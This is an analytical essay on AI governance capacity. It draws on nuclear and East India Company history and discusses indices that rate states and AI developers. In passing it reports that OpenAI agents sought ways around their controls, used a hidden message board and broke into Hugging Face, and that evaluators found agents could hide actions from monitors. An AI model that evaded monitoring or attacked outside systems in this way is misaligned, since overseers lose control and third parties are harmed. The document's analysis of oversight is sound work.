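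The Atomic Energy Act followed in 1946 and put a civilian commission in charge. Physical control took much longer. In 1960, visiting members of Congress found American bombs on allied aircraft in Europe with very little to stop an unauthorised launch. President Kennedy ordered coded locks for weapons in Europe in June 1962, almost 17 years after Hiroshima.

This history supports the view that an AI law can arrive within a year while the means to enforce a decision take many more, so the date of a statute is a poor measure of when a governance lag ends. The commission also had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 to separate those jobs. CAISI has a similar difficulty because it sits in a department whose main mission is economic growth.

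But the comparison with nuclear weapons fails in several ways. The American government built and owned all of its bombs, while private companies build the leading AI models. Segal puts US private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times the government's spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Inspectors can count and guard bomb material, but a thief can copy model weights. OpenAI's agents looked for a way around the controls on them, which a bomb cannot do. A government can keep its bombs in storage for decades, whereas AI is valuable mainly because people use it every day.

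### State, private or shared control

Under state control, a government would own the strongest models or direct the companies that make them. It could pause development without losing customers, although rival states might continue. It would need to recruit and keep engineers, protect the weights, and contain agents better than the British institute did in July. It would also need courts, legislators or officials able to refuse the head of government, who would then command both the models and the army. This last requirement is the strongest argument against state control, because more money would not meet it.

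Under regulated private control, companies keep their models, but a public body has power over some of their decisions. Just Security proposes that a regulator test each powerful model before broad release and hold back any that crosses a preset threshold, much as regulators test whether banks could survive a crisis. This requires clear thresholds, an appeals process and skilled testers who can finish within weeks. By design, the regulator would not oversee training or internal tests, so it would have had no authority over the run that attacked Hugging Face. Just Security also suggests licensing large training runs, which would extend oversight to training, but the computing power used to decide which runs need a licence is an imperfect measure of danger.

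Shared control would divide decisions among developers, governments or several states. An open letter described by Uuk asks the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. It also points out that the EU's most demanding rules rely on what developers report about themselves, and asks for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Shared control needs this capacity even more, along with a rule for settling disagreements, because otherwise whoever holds the model weights can proceed while the others argue.

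Regulated private control is the option that requires governments to build the least new capacity. The EU has much of the necessary law and the United Kingdom has many of the necessary testers, but neither has both. In the United States, the $100 million a year that Obernolte wants for CAISI is less than 0.1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2024. But the money alone would not have changed the June 2026 decision, because no law required anyone to follow CAISI's advice.

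## How is governance capacity measured?

Most indices of governance capacity record whether a government or developer has published rules and set up bodies to apply them, but few record whether those bodies have caught a serious problem or changed a decision. There is no single ratio of governance capacity to capability, because the two have no common unit and strength in one part of governance often can't make up for failure in another.

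### Inputs, arrangements and performance

An index of governance capacity can count inputs, such as staff, money and computing power. It can record whether arrangements such as laws, policies and committees exist. It can also measure performance, such as problems caught, decisions changed after a challenge, and stopping mechanisms tested.

Measures of inputs, arrangements and performance can give very different results, as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows. OpenAI had plenty of money, a monitoring tool and staff on call, so it would have scored well on inputs and arrangements. Yet two weeks before the attack, its staff looked into an alert and let the run continue. Only a measure of performance would have reflected that decision.

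Most indices rely on laws and policies, probably because these are usually public. Performance is harder to measure because the organisation usually holds the records, and a low incident count can mean either good control or poor detection.

### General measures of state capacity

The World Bank's government effectiveness indicator combines surveys and expert ratings of public services, the civil service, policymaking and the credibility of a government's commitments. It covers more than 200 countries and territories and mainly measures how well people think a government performs.

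The political scientists Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman used 21 indicators to estimate the capacity of 163 states from 1960 to 2015. Their statistical model treats capacity as not directly observable and each indicator as an imperfect measure of it. The indicators concern a state's ability to raise revenue, maintain order and administer its territory, so they mix inputs with performance.

A state that cannot collect taxes or keep competent civil servants will probably not run a good AI regulator, so these measures help rule countries out, but they are much less useful for telling capable states apart. The United States has high state capacity, yet its AI testing centre gets $10 million a year and had little influence on the government's main AI decision of 2026. Hanson and Sigman's estimates also end years before the first models that would be considered advanced today.

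The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, is closer to the subject. Its 2025 edition covers 195 governments and relies mostly on inputs, such as infrastructure, and arrangements, such as national AI strategies. But it mainly measures how ready a government is to benefit from AI, so it is a better guide to deployment capacity than to oversight capacity. For example, a country could improve its ranking by using AI in its tax office, even if it hired no one who can test a model.

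### Twenty-four countries and 22 indicators

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* in November 2026. The study concentrates on the risks of advanced AI. The conference's researchers asked 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries, such as whether the law requires anyone to report AI incidents. The answers determine a country's tier on each of 22 indicators, grouped into six dimensions. The five tiers run from D up to S, and the study treats the top two, A and S, as "relatively stable arrangements".

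| Dimension | Share of assessments in the top two tiers | Most widespread arrangement | Least widespread arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting standards (16 countries) | Resources and implementation (7) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Spotting signs of risk (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Cross-border warnings and exercises (7) |
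| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Deployment controls (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Responsibility for AI agents (about a third) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

Governments are better at writing standards and attending meetings than at the practical work of oversight. Two-thirds of the countries have stable arrangements for spotting signs of risk, but only a quarter have them for incident reporting. That fits the European Commission's experience in 2026, when it learned from the press about break-ins by some AI agents.

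The study mostly measures which governance arrangements exist, though it includes some measures of performance. A government that adopts a rule gets no credit for implementing it unless the researchers find a record of an investigation, an exercise or some other action. A country also can't make up for a missing essential with many minor points. To reach the top tier for laws, for example, a country needs a general AI law, binding duties for general-purpose models, rules on AI-generated content, a national strategy, ethical standards and at least one penalty or similar decision about a specific AI product.

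The second tier is much easier to reach. On the same indicator, a country needs only one investigation and one rule from a list, which includes a bill not yet passed by the legislature. A country with only a draft law and one data-protection inquiry into a chatbot could therefore count as having relatively stable arrangements. For standards, a country gets credit for adopting an international standard word for word. The difference between 16 countries for standards and 5 for deployment controls may therefore partly reflect how easy some conditions are to meet.

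The World Internet Conference acknowledges other limits. The researchers used only public information, up to 31 August 2026, and warn that failing to find an arrangement does not prove that a country lacks one. They do not add up a country's tiers or rank the countries. They chose the sample partly based on which countries had documents available, and only three of the 24 countries (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) are in the lower-middle- and low-income group, so the results are weak evidence about poorer countries in general.

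The study also leaves out military uses. This is a serious omission because a government that regulates chatbots carefully may have no comparable checks on its own army. American forces used Claude in operations in Iran.

Under the counting rules, an EU regulation counts separately for France, Germany and Italy, so one regulation can improve three of the 24 results. General cybersecurity law counts only if it mentions AI, which penalises countries that would handle an AI break-in under the same rules as any other.

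### Grades for developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI developers. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five answered. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains.

Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best, from A to F, and could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters into numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

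SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, rates developers on a percentage scale. The figures below come from its 2025 ratings, which it has since updated, so the index's winter 2025 edition is the closest comparison.

| Developer | AI Safety Index, winter 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | 20% |
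| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | 22% |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | 18% |

In July 2026, the index gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. OpenAI scored 2.28, which is 0.02 short of a C+, but one passage of the index lists its grade as a C+, so small differences in score should carry little weight.

The index relies mainly on the arrangements companies have in place. Its domain on current harms does include results, but these concern how models behave on benchmarks and in the world more than how well anyone oversees them. The domain closest to governance capacity covers company structure and whistleblower protection. Anthropic received a B in it, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta's policy looked reasonable on paper, but the reviewers found that the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which may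 well matter more to an employee deciding whether to speak up.

The index's 2026 results show the risk of relying on documents. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment because it ran broad tests and used outside testers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the results on 7 July, the day OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Four days later, agents began breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents' message board in May, before the institute stopped collecting evidence, but no public document mentioned it.

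The reviewers criticised OpenAI for finishing outside tests only after a period of broad internal use, and recommended that it assess the risks of internal use beforehand. They also found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the models in the index. Such a trial compares what people can do with a model to what similar people can do without it, for example when planning a biological attack.

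The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official statements are true, and that it often cannot distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. It can't judge how well developers protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, after improving the year before. A rating that depends on public documents could fall when a company publishes less and rise when it publishes more, even if nothing else changes.

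Companies also score higher on some of the Future of Life Institute's indicators for agreeing or cooperating with the institute. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. Each is one of ten indicators in its domain, so the effect on the overall grade is probably small. The institute wants its grades to put pressure on companies' reputations, which is a reasonable aim but not the same as measurement.

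A bigger problem for measuring the governance gap is that the index applies the same standards to every company, whatever its models can do. Anthropic's C+ suggests that it governs itself better than Mistral, which got an F, but Anthropic's gap could still be larger. It holds far more powerful models, including ones it considers too dangerous to sell openly, so it needs much better governance.

### Why the ratings disagree

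SaferAI and the AI Safety Index both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they rank Google DeepMind differently. SaferAI's 2025 ratings put it slightly behind Meta, while the winter 2025 index put it third and Meta sixth. SaferAI bases its ratings on the commitments in companies' published policies. Its founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google had done some good safety research but scored low because its policies contained few solid commitments. The AI Safety Index also counts research, outside testing and openness.

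A developer that works carefully but promises little will therefore score higher on the index, and one that promises a lot will score higher with SaferAI. A written commitment seems more useful than a research record for predicting what a company will do under pressure, but only if the company keeps it. Anthropic led both ratings in 2025, and in February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause.

Much of the disagreement between ratings disappears when they assess the same thing. The index used SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain, but its own experts set the grades. In July 2026 they gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Both companies had updated their frameworks by then, so some of the change may reflect those updates.

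*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers. It found that a company that adopted every leading practice already used by its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median (so the median was about 18 per cent). A typical developer could therefore improve a great deal by copying its competitors, but would still miss nearly half the marks. Low scores may be natural in such a young field. The assessment also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

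These three sources are not fully independent of one another. Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University of China, co-led the World Internet Conference study and sits on the AI Safety Index's panel. Two people from SaferAI contributed to the study, as did employees of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, who have an interest in how Chinese governance appears. These ties don't make the findings wrong, but agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

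### What a checkable answer contains

The four-part test from Rosenbacke and colleagues, applied earlier to OpenAI's pauses, depends much more on performance. It requires a named person, a date, a number that others can check, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A committee or a job title does not count as a named person, but the date may be in the future.

An organisation that has never used or tested a stop can still give a valid answer by saying so. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer "we have not yet stopped anything" to a description of a process. A reply that is missing any of the four elements doesn't count as an answer, however strong the rest is.

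Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn against treating a count of stops as a score, and think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is the most informative measure of control. Suppose two developers each record 200 major decisions in a year. At one, colleagues challenge 40 decisions before they take effect, ten of them change, and nobody has to stop anything. At the other, colleagues challenge two decisions, neither changes, and the company stops three launches after something goes wrong. The second developer would score higher on stops, but the first is correcting its mistakes earlier.

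A developer could inflate that number by logging trivial objections, and a company that makes good decisions in the first place would have little to change. The number means little until someone independent has read at least a sample of the records.

The test also works for governments. The US order that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 had a date and was an actual use of the power to stop a model, but the government published no figure that anyone could check. The European Commission has a responsible commissioner, a start date for its powers and a count of the requests it has sent. As of early December, it had never used its power to withdraw a model or announced a test of that power.

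### Why there is no single ratio

The ratio of Anthropic's 2.66 on the AI Safety Index to Claude Fable 5.2's 65 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, about 0.04, is meaningless. It would change if the publisher of either index rescaled its points, even if nothing about Anthropic had changed.

The same difficulty affects attempts to subtract capacity from need. Spruk (2026), in *Statehood Without Capacity*, defines a similar gap for states, between the recognition they receive from outsiders and their actual ability to govern:

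G = R − ψK

Here R is recognition, K is capacity, and ψ is a positive number that converts units of capacity into units of recognition. For AI, R could be the amount of governance a developer's models need. If R is 60 and K is 20, the gap is 40 when ψ is 1 and zero when ψ is 3. Nobody knows the right value of ψ for AI, partly because nobody has defined adequate governance.

Under the formula, if the need rises while capacity stays the same or falls, the gap widens whatever the value of ψ. Spruk is mainly interested in such a case, where a state gains recognition without becoming better at governing. But if need and capacity both rise, whether the gap widens or narrows can also depend on ψ. OpenAI's staff time on safety and its models' abilities both grew in 2026, so those two facts alone don't show whether its gap widened or narrowed.

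Ratios work when both sides share a unit. Northmere, the invented developer from earlier, gave its testers three of the eight weeks they needed, or 38 per cent. Maintainers had repaired 12 per cent of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by November. Time to build can likewise be compared with time to check. Each of these ratios measures one narrow thing, and there is no obvious way to combine them.

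### Averaging and multiplying

An overall score also requires a rule for combining the parts, usually by averaging them. Suppose a safety officer needs information, authority, independence and time, and an assessor scores each from 0 to 1. The officer has full information, authority and independence, but she receives the test results the day after the company publishes the model's weights. Her scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.75.

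Multiplying the scores gives 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, which describes her ability to prevent the release much better than their average of 0.75. The AI Safety Index uses an average, so Anthropic's B+ for sharing information helps offset its D+ for existential safety, the domain that covers plans for controlling far more capable systems.

Spruk's model gives a more general account of parts that depend on each other. A working state, in this model, needs control over the use of force, the ability to tax, an administration and a credible legal system. An improvement in any one of these is worth at least as much when the others are strong as when they are weak. If S is the effectiveness of the state and x and y are any two of the four capacities, the assumption is

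∂²S/∂x∂y ≥ 0.

Economists call this property supermodularity. A country with courts but no way to enforce their rulings gets little from better judges.

If an AI developer's oversight equals its ability to detect problems multiplied by its ability to stop them, then raising detection from 0.3 to 0.8 adds 0.4 to oversight when the ability to stop problems is 0.8, but only 0.1 when it is 0.2. A developer that can rarely stop problems therefore gains little from better monitors until it gets better at stopping them.

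The choice of rule also affects where a developer should spend its money. With scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, adding 0.1 to any of them raises the average by the same amount. If the scores are multiplied, raising the 0.2 to 0.3 increases the product by 50 per cent, while raising a 0.9 to 1 increases it by only 11 per cent.

Spruk's assumption is weaker than multiplication, though. The wording "at least as much" also allows a plain sum, in which improving one part adds the same amount whatever the others are. The assumption is also theoretical. Spruk uses the model to interpret one contested case, Palestine, which does not test whether the parts of AI governance behave in the same way.

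Multiplying the scores also has faults. Four parts that each score 0.8 multiply to 0.41, and eight such parts multiply to 0.17, so an assessor could make a developer look worse by dividing the same work into more parts. Multiplying also doesn't account for parts that can substitute for others. An automatic shutdown reduces the need for a person with time to decide, and a regulator with the power to block a release can make up for a timid board. A sensible rule would probably lie between averaging and multiplying, but nobody has the data to determine where.

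### A profile instead of a score

A profile avoids these choices by keeping the parts separate. The profile below lists five capabilities, the oversight each needs, and the evidence from 2026 that this oversight works. The ratings in the last column are judgments.

| Capability | Oversight it needs | Evidence that the oversight works | Strength of that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that run code during training and tests | Isolation, live monitoring and someone who can stop every copy | OpenAI widened its monitoring and fixed escape routes, mostly by its own account; outside evaluators found a way for agents to hide actions from the monitors | Weak to moderate |
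| Finding flaws in software | Vetting of users, and repairs that keep pace with discoveries | Developers vet users by criteria that outsiders can't fully check; maintainers had repaired 629 of 5,087 reported flaws | Weak for vetting; good evidence that repairs are too slow |
| Doing AI research | Reviewers who understand the work before the next model builds on it | People approve the work that Claude leads at Anthropic, but may not understand it | Weak |
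| Helping people make biological or chemical weapons | Realistic tests of how much a model helps, and filters that hold | Developers run tests and outsiders review some of them, but the AI Safety Index found no human uplift trials on its chosen models | Weak |
| Abilities in models with published weights | A sound decision before release, because nobody can recall the weights | 5 of 24 countries have relatively stable arrangements on the indicator that includes open models | Weak |

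The profile shows readers who disagree with a rating which piece of evidence to dispute, which is much harder to find with a single grade such as a C+. The profile also doesn't let strength in one row offset weakness in another, since good vetting of cybersecurity customers does not stop someone from misusing a published model. If OpenAI let outsiders watch its staff practice shutting down every copy of a model, only the first of the five rows would improve.

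## How does power held through AI differ from power over territory?

A ruler who wants to profit from a territory has to tax and administer the people who live there, whereas an AI developer can gain a great deal of power without governing anyone. The developer therefore has less reason to build institutions as its power grows. The closest historical case of a firm that acquired power before anyone had built institutions to govern it is the East India Company. But a government can restrain an AI developer much faster than the British Parliament restrained the Company, because the developer depends on a state for law, electricity and chips.

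### Deciding and carrying out

In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Weber (1919) defined a state as a community that successfully claims to be the only rightful user of physical force in a territory. Anyone else may use force only as far as the state permits. No AI developer comes close to meeting this definition.

Weber also thought that lasting rule requires an obedient staff and the material means to equip it. Officials obey partly because they would otherwise lose their salary and standing. AI agents have no salary or standing to lose, so a developer can add thousands of them without paying wages, but it can't use the threat of these losses to keep them obedient. Agents may then act in ways that nobody at the developer ordered, as happened at OpenAI with the attack on Hugging Face.

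Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, separated two things that people mean by a powerful state. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routinely negotiating with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. A Chinese emperor could in principle do as he liked with any subject, but he had trouble reaching one who lived far away. A modern democracy cannot behead its critics, yet it can tax people's income at source, which Mann says no state could do before about 1850. His four types of state combine the two kinds of power:

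| | Weak infrastructural power | Strong infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak despotic power** | Feudal, such as medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic, such as modern democracies |
| **Strong despotic power** | Imperial, such as ancient Rome | Authoritarian, such as the Soviet Union |

Inside its own service, an AI developer can change what its model will do without asking its users, and the change can reach customers around the world within a day. Outside the service, it has little power to impose decisions without consulting people or to put those decisions into effect. Mann made a similar point about General Motors, which in his view controlled the assembly of cars and some of the prospects of its workers, shareholders and customers, but did not rule the area around Detroit.

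Mann also observed that armies can usually punish people much farther away than their governments can rule. In the Falklands war of 1982, Britain could defeat Argentina but could not give the islands a political future. The same probably applies to AI-enabled hacking. Someone who holds a model that can break into networks in fifty countries can do damage in all of them, but cannot settle a land dispute or run a school by hacking. For now, AI increases a developer's ability to do damage at a distance much more than its ability to rule.

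### The East India Company in Bengal

The English East India Company received its first royal charter in 1600. Phillips and Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire*, call firms like it "company-states", because they traded for profit but held chartered powers of war, peace and rule. From 1661 the Company could raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian rulers, and from 1677 it could mint money. Its troops under Robert Clive conquered Bengal in 1757. In 1765 it obtained the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes, from the Mughal Empire. This gave it the taxes of about 10 million people, twice the population of England.

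The rains failed in Bengal, and famine followed in 1769–70. Warren Hastings, who became the East India Company's governor there in 1772, told the directors that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. He also reported that the Company had collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, because its officials had kept up the collections by force. Some later historians think the death toll was much lower, but the Company was clearly able to collect taxes well before it was able, or perhaps willing, to protect the people who paid them.

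Parliament had taken an interest in the Company's money before the famine. In 1767 the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year, but within three years wars, corruption and lost tea sales had left it in financial trouble and unable to pay. In 1772 it needed a bailout of £1.5 million. One of the conditions was the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a governor-general and gave the government more oversight. Parliament seems to have acted more because of the Company's debts than because of the deaths in Bengal.

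The new oversight was weak. In June 1782 Parliament called on the directors to remove Hastings, by then governor-general, for unlawfully imprisoning an Indian ruler. The directors agreed in August but changed their minds in October, after Hastings had gained ground in a war, saying the moment was too critical. Pitt's India Act of 1784 set up six commissioners to supervise the Company and forbade it to pursue schemes of conquest, but the Company fought two more wars against Mysore before the end of the century. Hastings left India at his own request in 1785. Parliament impeached him, but he was acquitted in 1795 after a seven-year trial.

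The first Act came eight years after the Company gained Bengal's revenue and the second came after 19 years, but the British government took over rule of India only in 1858, after 93 years. As with nuclear weapons, governments passed laws long before they had effective control. They have been quicker to legislate for AI. The EU's AI Act entered into force 20 months after ChatGPT's release, though the Commission had proposed a first version before the release.

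### How the Company came to claim sovereignty

Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, used the records of all 16,740 meetings that the Company's directors and shareholders held between 1678 and 1795 to study whether the Company thought of itself as a sovereign power. Few people used the word "sovereign" consistently at the time, so she mostly looked for claims about the Company's "rights".

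She found that the Company originally treated its authority as a privilege lent by Crown and Parliament, but increasingly claimed it as its own after conquering Bengal. In 1698 it petitioned Parliament to protect its "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but when it petitioned against government control in 1772, it referred only to its rights. In a shorter account for ProMarket, Srivastava quotes Clive telling Parliament in 1769 that the Company were "sovereigns" of a country larger than France and Spain combined, with an army of 50,000 men.

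Srivastava thinks war brought about the change, more through the peace talks that followed than through victory. To make a treaty with a French company or an Indian ruler, the directors had to say what they owned and by what authority. Between 1750 and 1775, discussion of sovereign rights rose around several such agreements and peaked in 1773, the year of the Regulating Act.

That peak may reflect the attack on the Company's charter, since a company in that position will naturally talk about its rights. The directors still appealed to the charter and the law of the land. They had also been ambitious long before Bengal, writing in 1689 that revenue "must make us a nation in India". The meeting records are good evidence that the Company's language changed, but weaker evidence that its view of itself changed.

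No AI developer claims anything like sovereignty. Anthropic has asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases, which is close to the opposite. In its dispute with the Pentagon, it did what any supplier may do under a contract. But the East India Company did not claim sovereignty in its early years either. If Srivastava is right, a similar claim by AI developers would first appear in their negotiations with governments.

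### The two kinds of power compared

| | Power over territory | Power held through AI |
|---|---|---|
| How someone acquires it | Conquest, inheritance, purchase or grant | Training a model, or buying, downloading or stealing one |
| Copying and theft | The new ruler gains what the old one loses | A thief can copy the weights while the developer keeps them |
| Speed of growth | Years or decades | Months |
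| Need for a population's cooperation | High, for taxes, labour and soldiers | Low for training, higher for sales and use |
| Cost of holding it | Soldiers and officials in every district | Little for storing the weights, a great deal for running them and keeping up with rivals |
| Who can take it away | Rebels, rival armies or a superior government | The host state or key suppliers, unless copies have spread |
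| Visibility of failure | Obvious to the people living through it | Sometimes invisible even to the victim |

The biggest difference for security is that model weights can be copied. A developer may not notice that its weights have been stolen, whereas a government knows when it has lost a province and can try to retake it. Recovering a stolen copy of the weights achieves nothing if the thief has made another. The thief still needs chips to run the model, which provides some protection against small groups but very little against a hostile state.

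Copying also limits how long anyone can keep an advantage. Mann's example is writing, which ancient Mesopotamian states developed to keep accounts and run their bureaucracies. Simpler alphabets later made it usable by traders and small trading peoples, who came to rival the old empires. Mann concludes that states do not keep control of such techniques. Writing took about two thousand years to spread, whereas Jack Clark of Anthropic expected open-weight models to match Mythos Preview within about two years. Wider access to such models would make it harder for one developer to dominate the others, but it would leave many more holders to oversee, including some that no government can find.

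Conquered territory also takes longer to absorb than new computing power. Each new district needs its own soldiers, records and tax collectors, so a conqueror who expands too fast usually runs out of them. A developer can double its computing power without doubling its reviewers and see no immediate failures. But the developer's power fades faster. A model that led the field in January may be ordinary by December, so the developer has to keep spending to stay powerful, whereas a province still produces grain after a decade of neglect.

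Faster communication does little for oversight if a developer is slow to notice or report a failure. Failure in Bengal was plain to anyone there, but news took about five months to reach London by ship. Messages now cross the world in under a second, but the Australian government did not hear about the access to its Medicare portal for 84 days.

### Why dependence on people builds institutions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states treat their citizens tolerably well largely because they need them to pay taxes, work and serve in the army. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to give them a vote. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders.

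A ruler who wants a share of the harvest from 500 villages needs a record of who farms which field, a collector in each district, and a court for villagers who say the collector cheated them. If the collectors take too much, people hide grain or leave, and next year's revenue falls. Even if the ruler doesn't care about the villagers, he has to learn about them and settle some of their complaints.

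Northmere, the invented developer from earlier, can double the number of its agents by ordering more chips. Its customers pay by card, so it needs engineers and an accounts department, but it gets paid whether or not anyone checks what the agents are doing. The ruler collects his revenue through administration, while Northmere spends money on oversight and benefits only if it prevents an accident, which may have harmed someone else instead of the company.

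The Company's record complicates this argument. The Company depended heavily on Bengal's taxes, and by the mid-1770s Hastings had set up a revenue board and two courts. But these came after the famine, and their main purpose was to collect revenue. Bengal's farmers had no vote in the Company, its shareholders lived five months away by sea, and it could use its army against anyone who refused to pay. The need for taxes gave the Company a reason to build an administration, but not to make it accountable to the people it taxed. Accountability probably requires taxpayers who can withhold something the ruler needs or fight back.

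Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with the example of rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from sources such as oil. These governments need less from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Norway is an exception, since it remained democratic after finding large oil deposits in 1969. It already had strong institutions, which suggests that a state can keep institutions it built while it still needed its citizens' money, even if it would not have built them afterwards.

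A developer does depend on its engineers, who can leave, and its customers, who can switch to a rival. The risk of losing them puts some pressure on it to control its systems, since customers don't want agents that delete company accounts. But customers mostly complain about failures that affect them, and agents can also harm organizations that aren't customers. OpenAI's agents could have harmed Hugging Face, as they did, whether or not it was a customer. When OpenAI's engineers threatened to leave in 2023, they did nothing for oversight, because they used their leverage against the board.

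### What a developer needs from a state

The East India Company could recruit and pay an army in Bengal, thousands of miles from the government that had chartered it. An AI developer is much easier for a state to reach. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) points out that a state could cut a developer off from the electricity grid, restrict its supply of chips or force it to use government data centres. A developer cannot hide or move quickly because its data centres need so much electricity. The paper cites an International Energy Agency forecast that the world's data centres will use around 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than double their current use.

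The hardware is also concentrated in very few countries. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing performance in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent, so two governments have jurisdiction over roughly nine-tenths of it. In June 2026, American export controls led Anthropic to suspend its two strongest models, a kind of control that Parliament never had over Hastings.

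Countries that host little of the hardware are in a weaker position. Segal warns that developers could cut them off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or online content. A small country could respond by banning the developer, but that would deprive its own hospitals and firms of the same service.

Even a strong state may hesitate to use its power. Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, compare the East India companies with SpaceX, whose share of the mass launched into orbit worldwide rose from under 10 per cent in 2014 to nearly 80 per cent in 2025. They argue that a government in a race with rivals is lenient with its leading company because restraining it might mean losing the race. As the government comes to rely on the company, reform gets harder and tends to wait for a crisis. The English East India Company made itself especially hard to restrain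 by buying up government debt.

Marcuzzi and Terzi think the same pattern could apply to AI. The events of 2026 partly support this, since the White House Accord followed a summer of break-ins and was voluntary. The EU seems to be an exception because it adopted its AI Act before any of those incidents, but it hosts none of the leading American or Chinese developers and so had less to lose by regulating them, roughly as their theory would predict. The comparison fits AI less well on monopoly, because several developers hold models of similar strength and a government that falls out with one can usually turn to another.

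### Are technology firms becoming sovereign?

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in 2021 that the largest technology companies were starting to act as sovereigns in competition with states. As quoted in The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*, he described digital space as beyond the reach of regulators and said these companies "exercise a form of sovereignty" over it. He also said their power to act was constrained. *Corporate Geopolitics* (Csernatoni, 2025) similarly describes a few technology billionaires as competing with states over the authority to govern.

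In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer recounts how Elon Musk's SpaceX used its Starlink satellites to keep Ukraine online during the war in 2022. Months later, Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian naval targets. He refused, and even the Pentagon could not persuade him. A private citizen had made a decision that would normally belong to a president or a defence minister.

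The power to withhold one service was real, but Ukraine's government still raised taxes and commanded the army. Withholding a service is more like General Motors refusing to sell trucks than a state giving orders. The distinction would matter less if an army depended on a single company for its communications, planning and targeting, because a refusal could then decide a battle.

Singh and Reuel object to treating the relationship between governments and AI companies as zero-sum, because each also strengthens the other. Governments give the companies subsidies, research grants, and favourable access to chips and energy. The companies supply governments with surveillance tools and weapons, and contribute to economic growth. Singh and Reuel admit that their cases come mainly from the great powers, and that it is hard to tell whether a company means to weaken a state or does so by accident.

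Singh and Reuel also cite Coroado (2023), who argues that large technology companies will probably not replace states, because economic power does not necessarily aim at political power and may be unable to replace it. Coroado adds that great wealth may still let a company capture political institutions or ignore them. That seems the more realistic danger. Comparing a company's market value with a small country's GDP, as Singh and Reuel do, is of little use in judging this danger, because neither figure measures whether anyone has to obey. GDP measures what a country produces in a year, while market value is what investors would pay for all of a company's future profits.

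Bremmer has since moved some way towards his critics. He now says technology companies and the state are fusing in the United States, partly because AI and other advanced technologies cannot grow without state support. He thinks business leaders there who once wanted to escape government are trying to capture it. In China, he says, the state controls the companies. This account is more convincing than his earlier picture of rival sovereigns, though what he says about Musk's influence dates from early in Trump's second term and partly describes one man's position.

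### How far the colonial comparison goes

*The Invisible Charter*, a paper on AI and colonialism, argues in its abstract that leading AI developers are repeating the Company's path from trade to government. On this view, countries that build services on foreign models they can't inspect or reproduce gradually lose the ability to set their own rules. The paper's proposed remedies include a guaranteed right for countries to move their services to another supplier.

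That remedy also shows a limit of the comparison. A ministry that dislikes its AI supplier can switch to a rival or run an open-weight model, though the cost may be high, whereas a farmer in Bengal could not choose another tax collector. The Company also had a legal right to wage war. Blumlo explains in *Review of Outsourcing Empire* that rulers created company-states before they separated public from private authority. A developer that raised an army today would be breaking the law. Describing a software contract as colonial rule exaggerates the developer's power and trivializes what happened in Bengal.

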